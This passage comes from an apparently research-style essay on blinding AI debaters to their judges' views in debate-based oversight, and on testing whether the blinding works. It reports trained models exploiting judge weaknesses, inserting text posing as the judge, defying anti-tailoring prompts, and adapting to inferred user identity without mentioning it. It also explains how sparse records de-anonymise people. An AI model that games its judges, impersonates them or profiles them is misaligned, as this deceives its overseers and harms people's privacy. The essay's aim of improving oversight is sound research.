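Language models are good at combining scattered clues like these. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited a well-known case in which researchers had identified people from anonymous film ratings published by Netflix. In the test with the fewest ratings per person, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older method. In other tests, the agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked to.

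Overall, a few questions in a single debate will seldom identify an ordinary judge but may often reveal which way that judge leans.

### Assigning the debate question

The operator can remove the clue in the debate question by drawing each question at random from a fixed list and assigning it to a judge. If A judges and B judges are equally likely to get each question, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the debaters can learn nothing about the individual judge from the question.

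The assignment has to be strict because judges' choices of topic can reveal their views. If half of the B judges in the example turned down debates about assisted dying, the judges who accepted would be 60 with view A and 20 with view B. A debater with this information could start from a 75% chance that its judge holds view A, instead of 60%. Matching judges to topics by interest or expertise would leak information in a similar way.

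A fixed list rules out the questions that people bring themselves. An operator who wants to keep those questions can swap them, so that each person judges a debate on someone else's question. The debaters may still work out what the person who wrote the question thinks, but that person doesn't give the verdict. This works only if the operator swaps questions at random, and it doesn't help someone who wants to judge a debate on their own question.

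### A shared question bank

Even if the operator assigns the topic, the questions a judge asks during the debate can still reveal information about the judge. To limit this, the operator can write a bank of questions in advance and let judges choose from it. Unlike the fixed form described earlier, which offers general requests such as "give evidence", the bank would contain questions about the issue, such as "How would the law protect people who feel they are a burden?"

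A question bank hides the judge's wording, but the judge's choice of question can reveal as much as a freely asked question would. The operator can remove this leak completely by putting every question in the bank to the debaters in every debate, or by choosing some at random, so that the questions don't depend on the judge. But debaters then spend time on points the judge doesn't care about, and may never address the one the judge finds confusing.

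A compromise is to mix the judge's choice with random ones. Suppose the bank has ten questions, the judge picks one, and the software adds two others at random without showing which one the judge picked. If judges pick the question about ending one's own life as often as they raised that objection in the example, the question appears in 46% of debates with a B judge and 30% of those with an A judge. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and seeing the question raises the probability of B only to about 50%. The judge still gets an answer, but the debaters must answer three questions instead of one.

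The operator could also remove the most revealing questions from the bank, but in debates about values these are often the most relevant ones. A debate on assisted dying that never mentioned religion would hide the judge's religious beliefs fairly well, but it would also leave out an argument that matters to many people.

### Pooling questions from several judges

Another option is to collect questions from several judges and send them to the debaters together, without names. Suppose five judges drawn from the pool read the same debate and one of them raises the objection. That judge has a 67% chance of holding view B, and each of the other four has a 34% chance. A debater that can't tell who asked must average over the five:

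(0.67 + 4 × 0.34) ÷ 5 = 0.41

That is barely above the 40% it started with. The result holds for a single judge chosen from the five, so the design works best when only one of them gives the verdict and the debaters don't know which. If all five vote, the debaters can tailor their arguments to the majority. Three objections from five judges would suggest that the panel leans towards B, whoever raised them. Pooling also takes five people's time for each debate.

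Debaters may be able to undo some of the pooling by working out which questions came from the same person. Pham and colleagues tested this on their chatbot conversations by trying to group them by person. They used a score that reaches 1 only when each group contains all of one person's conversations and nobody else's. Their methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random grouping. A debater could try to group questions in a similar way if each judge asked several in a debate. It would have much less to group if each judge asked only one question per debate and every debate had a new panel.

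## Verdict history and the make-up of the judge pool

A judge's questions can hint at their outlook, which then affects the verdict. A verdict can help a debater only if something carries it into later debates. The operator's software might put past verdicts in the debater's prompt, or a debater with its own memory might record each verdict under the judge's pseudonym. During training, no record is needed, because every verdict adjusts the debater's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

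No published study appears to have given AI debaters a judge's past verdicts and measured what they inferred. The nearest evidence comes from film ratings, court votes and research on personalised AI models.

### Five verdicts from one judge

Suppose many of the debates judged by the pool of 60 A judges and 40 B judges are about whether to follow a rule or make an exception. A judges back the rule-following side 80% of the time and B judges 40%. An A judge is therefore twice as likely as a B judge to give a verdict for the rule (80 ÷ 40), and a B judge is three times as likely as an A judge to give a verdict against it (60 ÷ 20).

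A debater learns that its judge decided five such debates and backed the rule in only one. The odds of A start at 1.5, double once and then fall to a third four times:

1.5 × 2 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 0.037

The probability of B has risen from 40% to about 96%. Other records tell the debater more or less than this.

| Verdicts for the rule, out of five | Probability that the judge holds view B |
|---|---|
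| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 2% |

About 22 judges in 100 would have three verdicts for the rule, which would barely change the debater's initial estimate of their view. Across the whole pool, the debater would correctly guess the views of 72 judges in 100 after one verdict, 84 after five and 91 after ten.

These figures assume that a judge's verdicts depend only on the judge's view and chance. But a judge may reject the rule four times because the debaters defending it argued badly, so a debater that multiplied the ratios would be too confident. The debater also has to know what each verdict was about, because it can't infer the judge's values from a list showing only that the first speaker won three debates out of five.

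Research on personalised models suggests that a short record can be useful even without such neat categories. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a person's choices between pairs of answers to estimate how much that person values different qualities in an answer. A debate verdict is the same kind of choice. In simulations, the method gave a range for each value that was meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges did so 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25, so the stated uncertainty was about right even with little data, though the ranges could still be wide. The simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumed, which real judges would not.

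A debater that has studied many judges could learn about a new one faster. *LoRe* (2025) describes a system that learns a few basic patterns of taste from many users, then needs only a few examples to estimate a new user's mixture of those patterns. Similarly, a debater with linked records of a whole pool could learn which verdicts tend to go together, then estimate each new judge's tastes after a handful of debates.

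### Finding a person in a sparse record

Records can also identify people, and the best-known demonstration is the Netflix case mentioned earlier. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

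Their program compared the known facts with every record and added up points for films with a similar rating and date, giving rare films more weight. It reported a match only if the best record scored well above the next best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without any dates, the program could single out 84% of subscribers from six correct ratings out of eight, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

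It worked because the data were sparse. Each subscriber had rated a tiny share of the available films, and hardly any two had rated the same ones. A judge's record is sparse in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 debates and each of 100 judges has decided 20 of them. If a debater knows two debates that its judge decided, perhaps because the judge mentioned them in a comment, there is about a 4% chance that anyone else in the pool decided both. With access to the full record under pseudonyms, the debater could identify the judge from the list of debates alone, then read the other 18 verdicts.

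Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried to link Netflix records to real names, using public ratings on the film site IMDb. They tested only a few dozen users, to comply with the site's terms, and found two very strong matches, which they could not independently confirm. From one man's Netflix record they inferred his politics, mainly from his ratings of a film about Noam Chomsky and of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, and guessed at his religious views. He had not revealed either in his public ratings. Debate verdicts would need less interpretation, since many would already be about politics or morals.

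### Predicting votes on the US Supreme Court

Court judges leave a public record of decisions, and researchers have tested how well it predicts their next vote. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) built a model that predicted whether each US Supreme Court justice would vote to reverse the decision under review. It covered cases from 1816 to 2015 and used only information available before each ruling.

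The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. Its inputs included the issue, the court the case came from and the identity of the justice. The team also calculated how often each justice had voted to reverse and how often they had dissented, their average position between left and right, and how far that position was from the lower court's decision.

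| Method | Justices' votes predicted | Case outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Most common result of the previous ten terms | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Full model | 71.9% | 70.2% |

Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the base rate. The full model added 5.7 percentage points for individual votes, and some of that came from facts about the case rather than the justice's record. The team chose the simple rule's ten-term window with hindsight, which made the rule harder to beat. The model's lead over the simple rules shrank under Chief Justice Roberts, and Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the court had changed in some lasting way.

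A debater might do better than this with its own judges. The Supreme Court hears cases that lower courts found difficult, and justices can vote to reverse for technical reasons unrelated to politics. An operator who repeatedly ran the same kinds of moral dilemma would produce cleaner data. However, predicting a vote is easier than changing it. A debater that knows its judge will probably reject the rule still has to find an argument that persuades the judge to accept it, or choose the other side if the format allows.

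### The French ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's March 2019 justice reform, *LOI no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019* (2019), restricts this kind of analysis. At the time, France was putting its court decisions online as open data, which would have let anyone compile the record of a named judge.

Under the wording in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, nobody may reuse the identity data of magistrates or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Violations carry criminal penalties. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 800*, which the government proposed and parliament adopted, extended the protection to the clerks of commercial courts.

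The reasons were similar to those for blinding debaters. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by pommedeterresautee, a developer whose testimony the justice ministry cited, reports that officials feared people would score individual judges, target them with personal campaigns and go "forum shopping", which means bringing a case wherever the judges look favourable. They also worried that the public would lose trust if outcomes seemed to depend on the judge rather than the law.

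Hiding judges' names completely was more contentious. Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement no CL721*, argued that no country in Europe concealed its judges' names and that the openness of court proceedings was a constitutional principle. Their amendment, which lapsed, would have kept the names visible but banned their reuse.

Debate operators could copy the French approach and ban anyone from compiling or analysing a single judge's verdicts. This would restrain staff and outside developers, whom the operator can sanction, but it would do less to restrain the debater. The French wording sensibly covers the effect of an analysis as well as its purpose, since training could produce a profile that nobody asked for. It covers only identity data, though, and a debater in training can learn a lot from verdicts with no identity attached.

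### Learning the majority's taste

Even if the operator keeps past verdicts out of every prompt, removes anything that links one debate to another, and calls every judge "the judge", a debater in the 60/40 pool that assumes its judge holds view A will be right 60% of the time. It can therefore write for the view its judge probably holds.

The debater doesn't need to be told the base rate, because training rewards whatever works on most judges. In the earlier example, the argument from liberty, which suits A judges, wins 58% of debates when the debater uses it on everyone, while the argument from fairness wins 52%. Thousands of unlinked verdicts would push the debater towards liberty. This base-rate targeting would mean that the 40 B judges kept hearing arguments suited to A judges.

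Ordinary AI training works in much the same way. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that developers commonly assume people share the same preferences and combine their feedback by majority vote or a similar method. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward fitted to both rates the two styles about equally, so it satisfies neither user. If 60 users preferred one style and 40 preferred the other, the average would lean towards the style the 60 preferred.

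In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, models learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses from its verdicts alone. The critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text without ever seeing a record of past decisions. In a version with no critic, the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Averaging eight votes from the same judge model reduced random variation but did not remove the judge's fixed weaknesses.

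Telling the debater not to tailor its arguments to the judges may not help. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and another that asked for the strongest case against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but conceding lost points, so it later rarely did, and both prompts led to the same nitpicking. A debater told not to appeal to the majority's politics would face the same pressure to ignore its instructions.

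Some weaknesses are so common that almost every judge has them. Liu and colleagues cite research in which even professional judges showed hindsight bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. A debater can exploit these biases in any pool, however carefully the operator selects the judges.

### How lopsided real pools are

The 60/40 split is invented, but published figures suggest that real pools are often less even. The feedback that trains AI models has tended to come from a small group of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, and later published the results of a voluntary survey of their backgrounds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, surveyed 21 of its workers and found that they were more likely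 to be White and American.

There is more data on the politics of workers who label text for AI research. *COBRA Frames* (2023) had 109 people from the United States and Canada assess offensive statements. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) analysed the workers behind SBIC, a collection of posts labelled for offensiveness. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) began with a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) recruited 200 people there for research on misinformation. The table's last column leaves out neutral and independent workers to make the pools easier to compare with the 60/40 example.

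| Pool | Liberal or Democrat | Conservative or Republican | Left-leaning share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *COBRA Frames* | 59% | 19% | 75% |
| SBIC, in *Everyone's Voice Matters* | 63% | 20% | 76% |
| *Vicarious Offense*, pilot | 66% | 23% | 74% |
| *In Crowd Veritas* | 46% | 28% | 62% |

In three of the four pools, a debater that assumed a partisan judge leaned left would be right about three-quarters of the time. GPT-4o was about as accurate when it guessed people's party from all their political texts on Debate.org, but the debater would need no text. The workers in these pools weren't debate judges, and an operator who recruited elsewhere would get a different mix, but one who hires from the same marketplaces should expect a similar lean. A debater could expect it too, since research papers publish these figures and a language model may well have been trained on them.

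The skew matters more if politics influences the labels. *Everyone's Voice Matters* cites Sap and colleagues' finding that workers' identities and beliefs were closely related to how toxic they rated a text.

An operator may also know details that could identify its judges but lack others that could affect their verdicts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six people in Germany to label comments about immigrants. It reports their ages, gender, ethnicity, employment and first languages. Only two were non-native speakers of German, one from a Portuguese-speaking and one from a Japanese-speaking background, so a slight trace of either language in an annotator's writing would be enough to identify that person. The six were not asked about their politics, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation because political views may affect how people read comments on immigration.

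### Panels and AI judges

When several judges vote on each debate, the pool's majority view matters more and each judge's own view matters less. If 60% of the pool holds view A, a debater facing a single judge will face an A judge 60% of the time. A judges will form the majority about 68% of the time on a panel of five, and about 73% of the time on a panel of nine. A debater that always appeals to view A will therefore match the panel's majority more often as the panel grows.

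Discussion among the judges can strengthen the effect. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested this with panels of three copies of one AI model, some of which they had instructed to hold false beliefs. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time during deliberation, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. A debater that persuades the majority may therefore gain some of the minority's votes without having to persuade those judges itself.

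Panels still have advantages. Among people in the same study, the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, a larger gain than a single judge made. A panel's make-up mattered more than its size. Going from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference, and where most members shared a false belief, voting preserved it.

Part of the reason is that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine leading models from seven families, and the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives the result. The calculation uses a standard formula from survey statistics:

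effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always err together. Nine judges with a correlation of about 0.44 are worth two independent votes. Copies of one model have more strongly correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.944 among judges based on Qwen3 in one test. At 0.944, nine judges are worth about 1.05 independent votes.

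The same paper found that juries mixing models from different companies also did worse than independent judges would have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) took questions that a majority of its AI judges got wrong and removed one cluster of similar judges at a time. On one test set, removing a single cluster made the majority correct on 150 of 319 such questions. A debater that learned to please such a cluster could win many debates without persuading the other judges. AI judges may also prefer writing by their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this preference in all four families it tested, so a panel's decisions depend on which families are on it.

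These experiments measured errors on questions with reference answers, and AI models might share moral leanings more or less than they share errors. If the two are shared to a similar degree, hiding which model in a pool is judging leaves a debater with little uncertainty about the judge's views. A debater trained against copies of one judge model can predict its judge's view once it has learned that model's preferences.

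### What rotation, pseudonyms and delay can do

An operator can interfere with each route from verdicts to debaters, but no single measure closes all of them.

| Measure | Record in the prompt | Memory linked by pseudonym | Training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave past verdicts out of prompts | Closed | Open | Open |
| Give a fresh pseudonym for every debate | Shows only the pool | Closed, unless another clue links the debates | Open |
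| Rotate judges | Shorter records | Shorter records | Individual quirks average out, shared leanings stay |
| Delay verdicts | Closed until release | Closed until release | Slower, but open |
| Release only totals | Shows only the pool | Closed | Open to the pool's leaning |
| Balance the pool | Open | Open | No majority to favour on the balanced trait |

Fresh pseudonyms stop a debater from building the five-verdict record in the first example. If a judge keeps the same pseudonym for a month, that month's debates form a small record like those Narayanan and Shmatikov could match. They also warned that once someone has tied a record to a real name, its owner can't mention anything distinctive from it under a new pseudonym without linking that pseudonym to the name. A judge whose history has leaked therefore needs to avoid referring to past debates or leave the pool.

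Rotation means spreading debates over many judges and limiting how often each one returns. If 100 judges decide 1,000 debates, each gives ten verdicts on average. With 1,000 judges, each gives only one, so there are no two verdicts from the same judge to link. This protection holds even if the pseudonyms fail, but recruiting and instructing ten times as many people is expensive.

Rotation also keeps a debater from learning the oddities of a single judge, because training with hundreds of judges rewards only habits that work on many of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that averaging the scores of AI judges suppresses the errors peculiar to each judge but can't remove those they all share. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human judgments, which a system can overcome by asking more often, from systematic error,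 which needs a separate solution. Replacing the whole pool from time to time probably won't remove shared biases either if the operator recruits the new judges the way it recruited the old ones.

Delaying the release of verdicts stops a debater from using a morning verdict in an afternoon debate. If the operator waits until a judge has left the pool, anything the debater learns about that judge is useless. But training eventually needs the verdicts, and the pool as a whole will still lean the same way when they are released, so the debater can learn that leaning from them.

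Releasing only totals hides individuals better, but it shows the debater the pool. If 60% of judges hold view A, the rule-following side should win 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of debates. A debater that knows how A and B judges tend to vote can work backwards:

share of A judges = (64% − 40%) ÷ (80% − 40%) = 60%

This estimate could easily be off by 24 percentage points with 100 verdicts, but would usually be within five points with 2,500. Adding random noise to the totals can limit what they reveal about any one judge, but totals accurate enough to be useful would still reveal the pool's overall leaning. Totals are also a poor training signal, because the debater can't tell which of its arguments won.

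### Balancing the pool

The remaining option is to change the base rate. If half the judges hold view A and half hold view B, a debater with no other information can only guess which view a judge holds. Balancing the pool also changes which arguments training rewards. Suppose a third argument persuades 57% of both groups. In the 60/40 pool, it does slightly worse than the argument from liberty, which wins 58% of the time. In an evenly split pool, liberty and fairness each win 55% of the time, so the third argument does best.

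Operators can balance the pool with quotas. After its pilot study found 66% Democrats and 23% Republicans, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* reserved 18 of the 20 places on each batch of work for equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The final pool was 35% Democrat, 35% Republican and 30% independent. An operator with a lopsided pool can also keep everyone and toss a coin before each debate to decide which view the judge should hold, then pick a judge who holds it. In the 60/40 pool, each B judge would then serve one and a half times as often as each A judge and leave a longer record of verdicts.

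A quota balances only the trait it applies to. The SBIC workers were fairly evenly split between women (55%) and men (42%), but 82% were White and liberals outnumbered conservatives by three to one. Party is a better trait to balance for political questions, but some of those questions would still have a lopsided panel. In the *In Crowd Veritas* pool, 85% of workers wanted more environmental regulation and 9% didn't. Even if every opponent was a Republican, opponents would make up only about a third of the Republicans, so a panel split evenly between the two parties would contain at most 16% opponents. A debater arguing about the environment could still be fairly confident that flattering supporters of regulation would appeal to most of the panel.

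Balancing more traits at once soon becomes impractical. Seven yes-or-no traits make 128 combinations, more than the number of judges in a pool of 100. It would be more effective to ask judges for their views on the question itself and balance those, but the operator would have to ask again for each new question. The operator would also have to keep the answers from the debaters, because they would be more useful to a debater than anything else it could steal.

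An even split also makes other leaks more useful to debaters. Learning the judge's view raises a debater's chance of winning by 15 percentage points in the balanced pool, compared with 12 in the 60/40 pool, so an operator who balances the pool has more reason to keep changing the judges' pseudonyms.

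## How to test whether blinding has worked

An operator who balances the pool, changes the judges' pseudonyms and paraphrases their comments still won't know how much the debaters can infer. To find out, the operator can ask the debaters about the judge, train a separate program to guess, change the judge's cues and see whether the arguments change, or compare win rates. All four require a private record of each judge's view on the question, which the operator can collect before the debate.

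### Asking the debater

Clinical trials already use this test. Patients who aren't supposed to know whether they received a treatment or a placebo say which they think it was. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed a score for such answers that has become a standard measure. In a debate, the operator would calculate it once for A judges and once for B judges:

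blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers

Suppose debaters guess the views of 100 A judges. They are right 50 times, wrong 20 times, and say "don't know" 30 times. The index is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.30. It would be 1 if they were always right, −1 if they were always wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common.

In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) list 0.2 and 0.3 as cutoffs below which blinding counts as successful, but describe them as ad hoc. Both look too lenient for debate. If nobody answers "don't know", an index of 0.2 means that 60% of guesses are right, and training could turn even that small advantage over chance into many extra wins.

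The two groups need separate scores because a debater that labels every judge A is right about all the A judges without knowing anything about them. The table shows what four kinds of debater would score in the earlier pool of 60 A judges and 40 B judges. The last column is the share of A judges the debater labels A, minus the share of B judges it labels A.

| How the debater guesses | Index for A judges | Index for B judges | Difference in "A" guesses |
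|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A or B by coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A for city judges, B for rural ones | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Always correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a single score for the whole pool, the first debater would get (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.20. This looks like a small leak, even though that debater can't tell any two judges apart.

In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, nearly all patients believed they had received the real treatment, whether or not they had. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. Of the 21 patients who had the sham version, 19 also guessed that they had real acupuncture, for an index of −0.81.

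The measure in the last column comes from *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024), which argues that blinding has succeeded if both groups hold the same beliefs, even if 90% of people in each guess the same treatment. This criterion suits debate well, since a debater that guesses A for every judge has learned only the base rate. The separate scores are still useful for showing which judges are easier to identify, such as B judges in the third row.

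Small tests give imprecise scores. With 100 judges in each group and evenly split guesses, the 95% confidence interval for each index runs from −0.20 to 0.20.

### Getting a usable answer

A "don't know" answer is hard to interpret. In a heart trial run by some of Petroff's team, 29% of patients gave this answer at one site and 72% at another. The team attributed the gap to how staff and patients interacted, and recommends leaving the option out. But patients who choose it may honestly not know. When staff in a 1994 statin trial asked such patients to guess anyway, 124 of the 246 who guessed were right, almost exactly half.

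An AI debater's "don't know" deserves less trust, because developers often train models not to speculate about people's personal traits. Vague answers are no more trustworthy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, one of a chatbot's guesses about people's politics described a pragmatic person who valued evidence, a description that would flatter supporters of almost any party.

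A multiple-choice question avoids both problems. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this format in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* to find out what models believed about their users. They read the probability the model gave each option, not just its final choice. Because models can favour an option for its position in the list, they also rotated the options, varied the question's wording and averaged the results. An operator could ask about the judge's view in the same way, instead of asking for a name as the New York University form did.

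The operator should ask who the debater thinks the judge is after the last speech but before releasing the verdict, because the verdict would give the answer away. It is best to ask a separate copy of the debater, because asking during the debate might prompt the debater to start profiling the judge.

### What debaters infer but don't report

Even a well-designed question can fail to reveal what a model has inferred. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models in conversations with simulated users. Some users never stated their race, age, gender or social class, but talked about foods, hobbies and other things stereotypically linked to one group. When these users asked, for example, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

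The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a trait from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Google's Gemma model predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. The effect was smaller in Llama, where the rate rose from 0% to 24.6%.

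Indirect questions sometimes revealed these inferences. When a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A debate operator could similarly ask a debater which of two arguments would work better on this judge. Holmov and colleagues also cite research in which leading models adapted their behavior to the user's inferred identity but rarely mentioned doing so.

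Good guesses therefore show that information is getting through, but poor guesses do little to show that it isn't.

### Training an outside classifier

A classifier can test for the same information without relying on the debater to report it. The operator collects many finished debates and labels each with the judge's view. The operator then trains the classifier on exactly what the debaters saw, including the debate question, the paraphrased comments, their order and any timing information, and tests whether it can predict the views of judges who weren't in the training data.

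If the classifier is right for 72% of judges in the 60/40 pool, it beats the 60% base rate by 12 percentage points. This is a lower bound on leakage, because a better classifier might find more. The leakage matters even if current debaters don't detect the cues, because a debater that can detect them may learn to use them.

The operator can find the source of the leak by giving the classifier information in stages. Suppose it scores 60% from the debate question alone, 69% once it sees which objections the judge raised, and 72% once it sees the paraphrased wording. In that case, most of the leak comes from the objections, and a better paraphraser could remove only about three points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends a similar series of baselines for interpreting probes and points out that a high score may mean very little without a baseline.

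If comments by the same judge appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier may recognise the judge instead of learning what B judges have in common. This is a real leak if debaters meet the same judges repeatedly, so it helps to run the test with and without this overlap. Where debaters could link a judge's comments, the classifier should receive them together, because Lee and colleagues found that combining several texts improved guesses about a person's politics.

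A score near 60% might only mean that the classifier is weak. Garg tested one that counted short runs of letters and words to judge whether statements were true. After training on comparisons of numbers, it did no better than chance on translations between Spanish and English. With the same training and test sets, probes on a language model's activations were right 97% of the time. A word-counting program could miss signs of a judge's outlook that a language model would pick up, so the classifier should be at least as capable as the debaters.

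The classifier also lacks what the debater learned in training. If the debater has learned from 500 earlier verdicts what this pool tends to reject, a classifier that sees only the current transcript will underestimate how much information the debater has.

### Swapping the judge's cues

The swap test measures whether debaters act on the cues. The operator saves a debate up to one of the judge's comments, then makes two versions that differ only in that comment. Both comments make the same request, but one uses the words of an A judge and the other uses those of a B judge. The operator runs both comments through the usual paraphraser, has the debater write its next speech many times from each version, and compares the two sets of speeches.

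Language models write something different each time, so the comparison must account for how much speeches vary when the comment stays the same. Suppose the debater leads with liberty in 70 of 100 speeches after the A comment and 45 of 100 after the B comment, a difference of 25 points. If two batches written after the same comment typically differ by about five points, most of the 25-point difference is due to the cue.

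Timoneda (2026) ran a similar test on six AI assistants in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Across 7,500 scripted conversations, users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk. They then asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza, pressed twice for a direct answer, and asked the assistant to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10.

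All six assistants went along with the user's taste in pizza, but they differed on abortion. OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's position, Google's Gemma refused to take a side with anyone, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Anthropic's Claude gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, without moving towards their view. Timoneda counted refusals as results too, because measuring only the positions that assistants took would have missed Claude's pattern. A debater seldom refuses to argue, but it can leave an argument out, so the operator should compare omissions as well as additions.

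These assistants weren't trying to win a debate, and their developers may have trained them to be cautious about politics. A debater rewarded for winning verdicts might adapt more.

If several cues change at once, the operator won't know which one the debater responded to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separately varies politically loaded terms, the premise of a question and information about the person asking, while keeping the underlying question the same. Loaded terms are the easiest of these for a paraphraser to remove, so it helps to know how much of the effect they cause.

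Another way to detect tailoring is to show readers a speech and ask which of three judges the debater wrote it for. If they are right much more than a third of the time, the speech probably contains signs of tailoring. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, used a related method to test whether AI-written film characters adapted to the people they were talking to. Readers chose a character's biography from three options, sometimes with information about the other speaker. Human readers were right 50.9% of the time when they had all of this information and 35.1% of the time, close to chance, when they had none. This suggests that the characters' lines depended on who was listening, though the lines came from both human-written and AI-written dialogues.

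That method can also make tailoring look more skilful than it is. Without further training, the model often copied unusual words from the biographies, so an AI reader could easily recognise the speakers. In a debate, a speech that quotes the judge's comment would have the same effect, so the operator should remove direct quotations before showing speeches to readers.

The swap test doesn't work well on the content of a judge's questions. If one judge asks about religious objections and another about safeguards, a good debater will give them different answers. The operator can look for changes in the parts of the speech that don't answer the question, but the line between tailoring and answering is often unclear. The test also can't detect a debater that has learned to write for the majority, because its speeches would be the same whichever judge it faced.

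### Comparing win rates

An argument can change without becoming more persuasive, so the operator also needs to know whether the cues help debaters win. The outcome test compares three conditions: the debater learns the judge's view, gets the usual blinded version of the judge's comments, or gets nothing specific to the judge. The opponent is the same model in all three conditions and never receives cues, so the two sides' advantages can't cancel out, as they may have in the judge-reveal experiment on COVID-19 claims.

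Suppose the debater wins 60% of debates when it knows the judge's view, 56% when blinded, and 50% with no cues. Knowing the judge's view is worth 10 points, and blinding removes 4 of them:

share of the advantage removed = (60 − 56) ÷ (60 − 50) = 40%

The debater still gains the other 6 points from the blinded comments. Both figures are worth reporting, because the 40% depends on how well the debater uses the judge's view in the first condition. If a more skilful debater won 70% of debates there and still won 56% when blinded, blinding would have removed 70% of the advantage, but the debater would still gain the same 6 points from the comments.

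The test needs a lot of debates. With 1,000 in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% estimate runs from about 2% to 78%. With 10,000, it narrows to between 28% and 52%. Running that many is practical only with AI judges, which may not respond to tailoring the way people do.

The remaining 6 points aren't all due to tailoring either, because a debater that reads the judge's comments can also clear up a misunderstanding, which it can't do in the third condition. The operator should treat the 6 points as a rough upper limit on what this debater gains from tailoring to the individual judge.

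The third condition is not fully neutral either, because a debater with no cues can still write for the judge it expects. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models adapt to the person they imagine is asking even when the prompt doesn't describe anyone. If the debater favours the majority's view in all three conditions, comparing the conditions will largely miss the effect. The operator can look for it by comparing the win rates for A judges and B judges within the third condition.

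### Reading the debater's activations

An operator with access to the debater's internals can use probes to look for inferences that the debater doesn't report. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from a Llama 2 chat model's activations. They used conversations in which AI models played users with known traits. After the user's last message, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at that point. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

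Garg found that a simple classifier could score 92% to 98% from the text of those conversations alone. AI models had written the conversations to make the traits apparent, so the probes' accuracy can't establish whether the chat model had built a representation of its user. An operator who trains a probe should therefore compare its accuracy with that of an outside classifier that reads the same transcripts.

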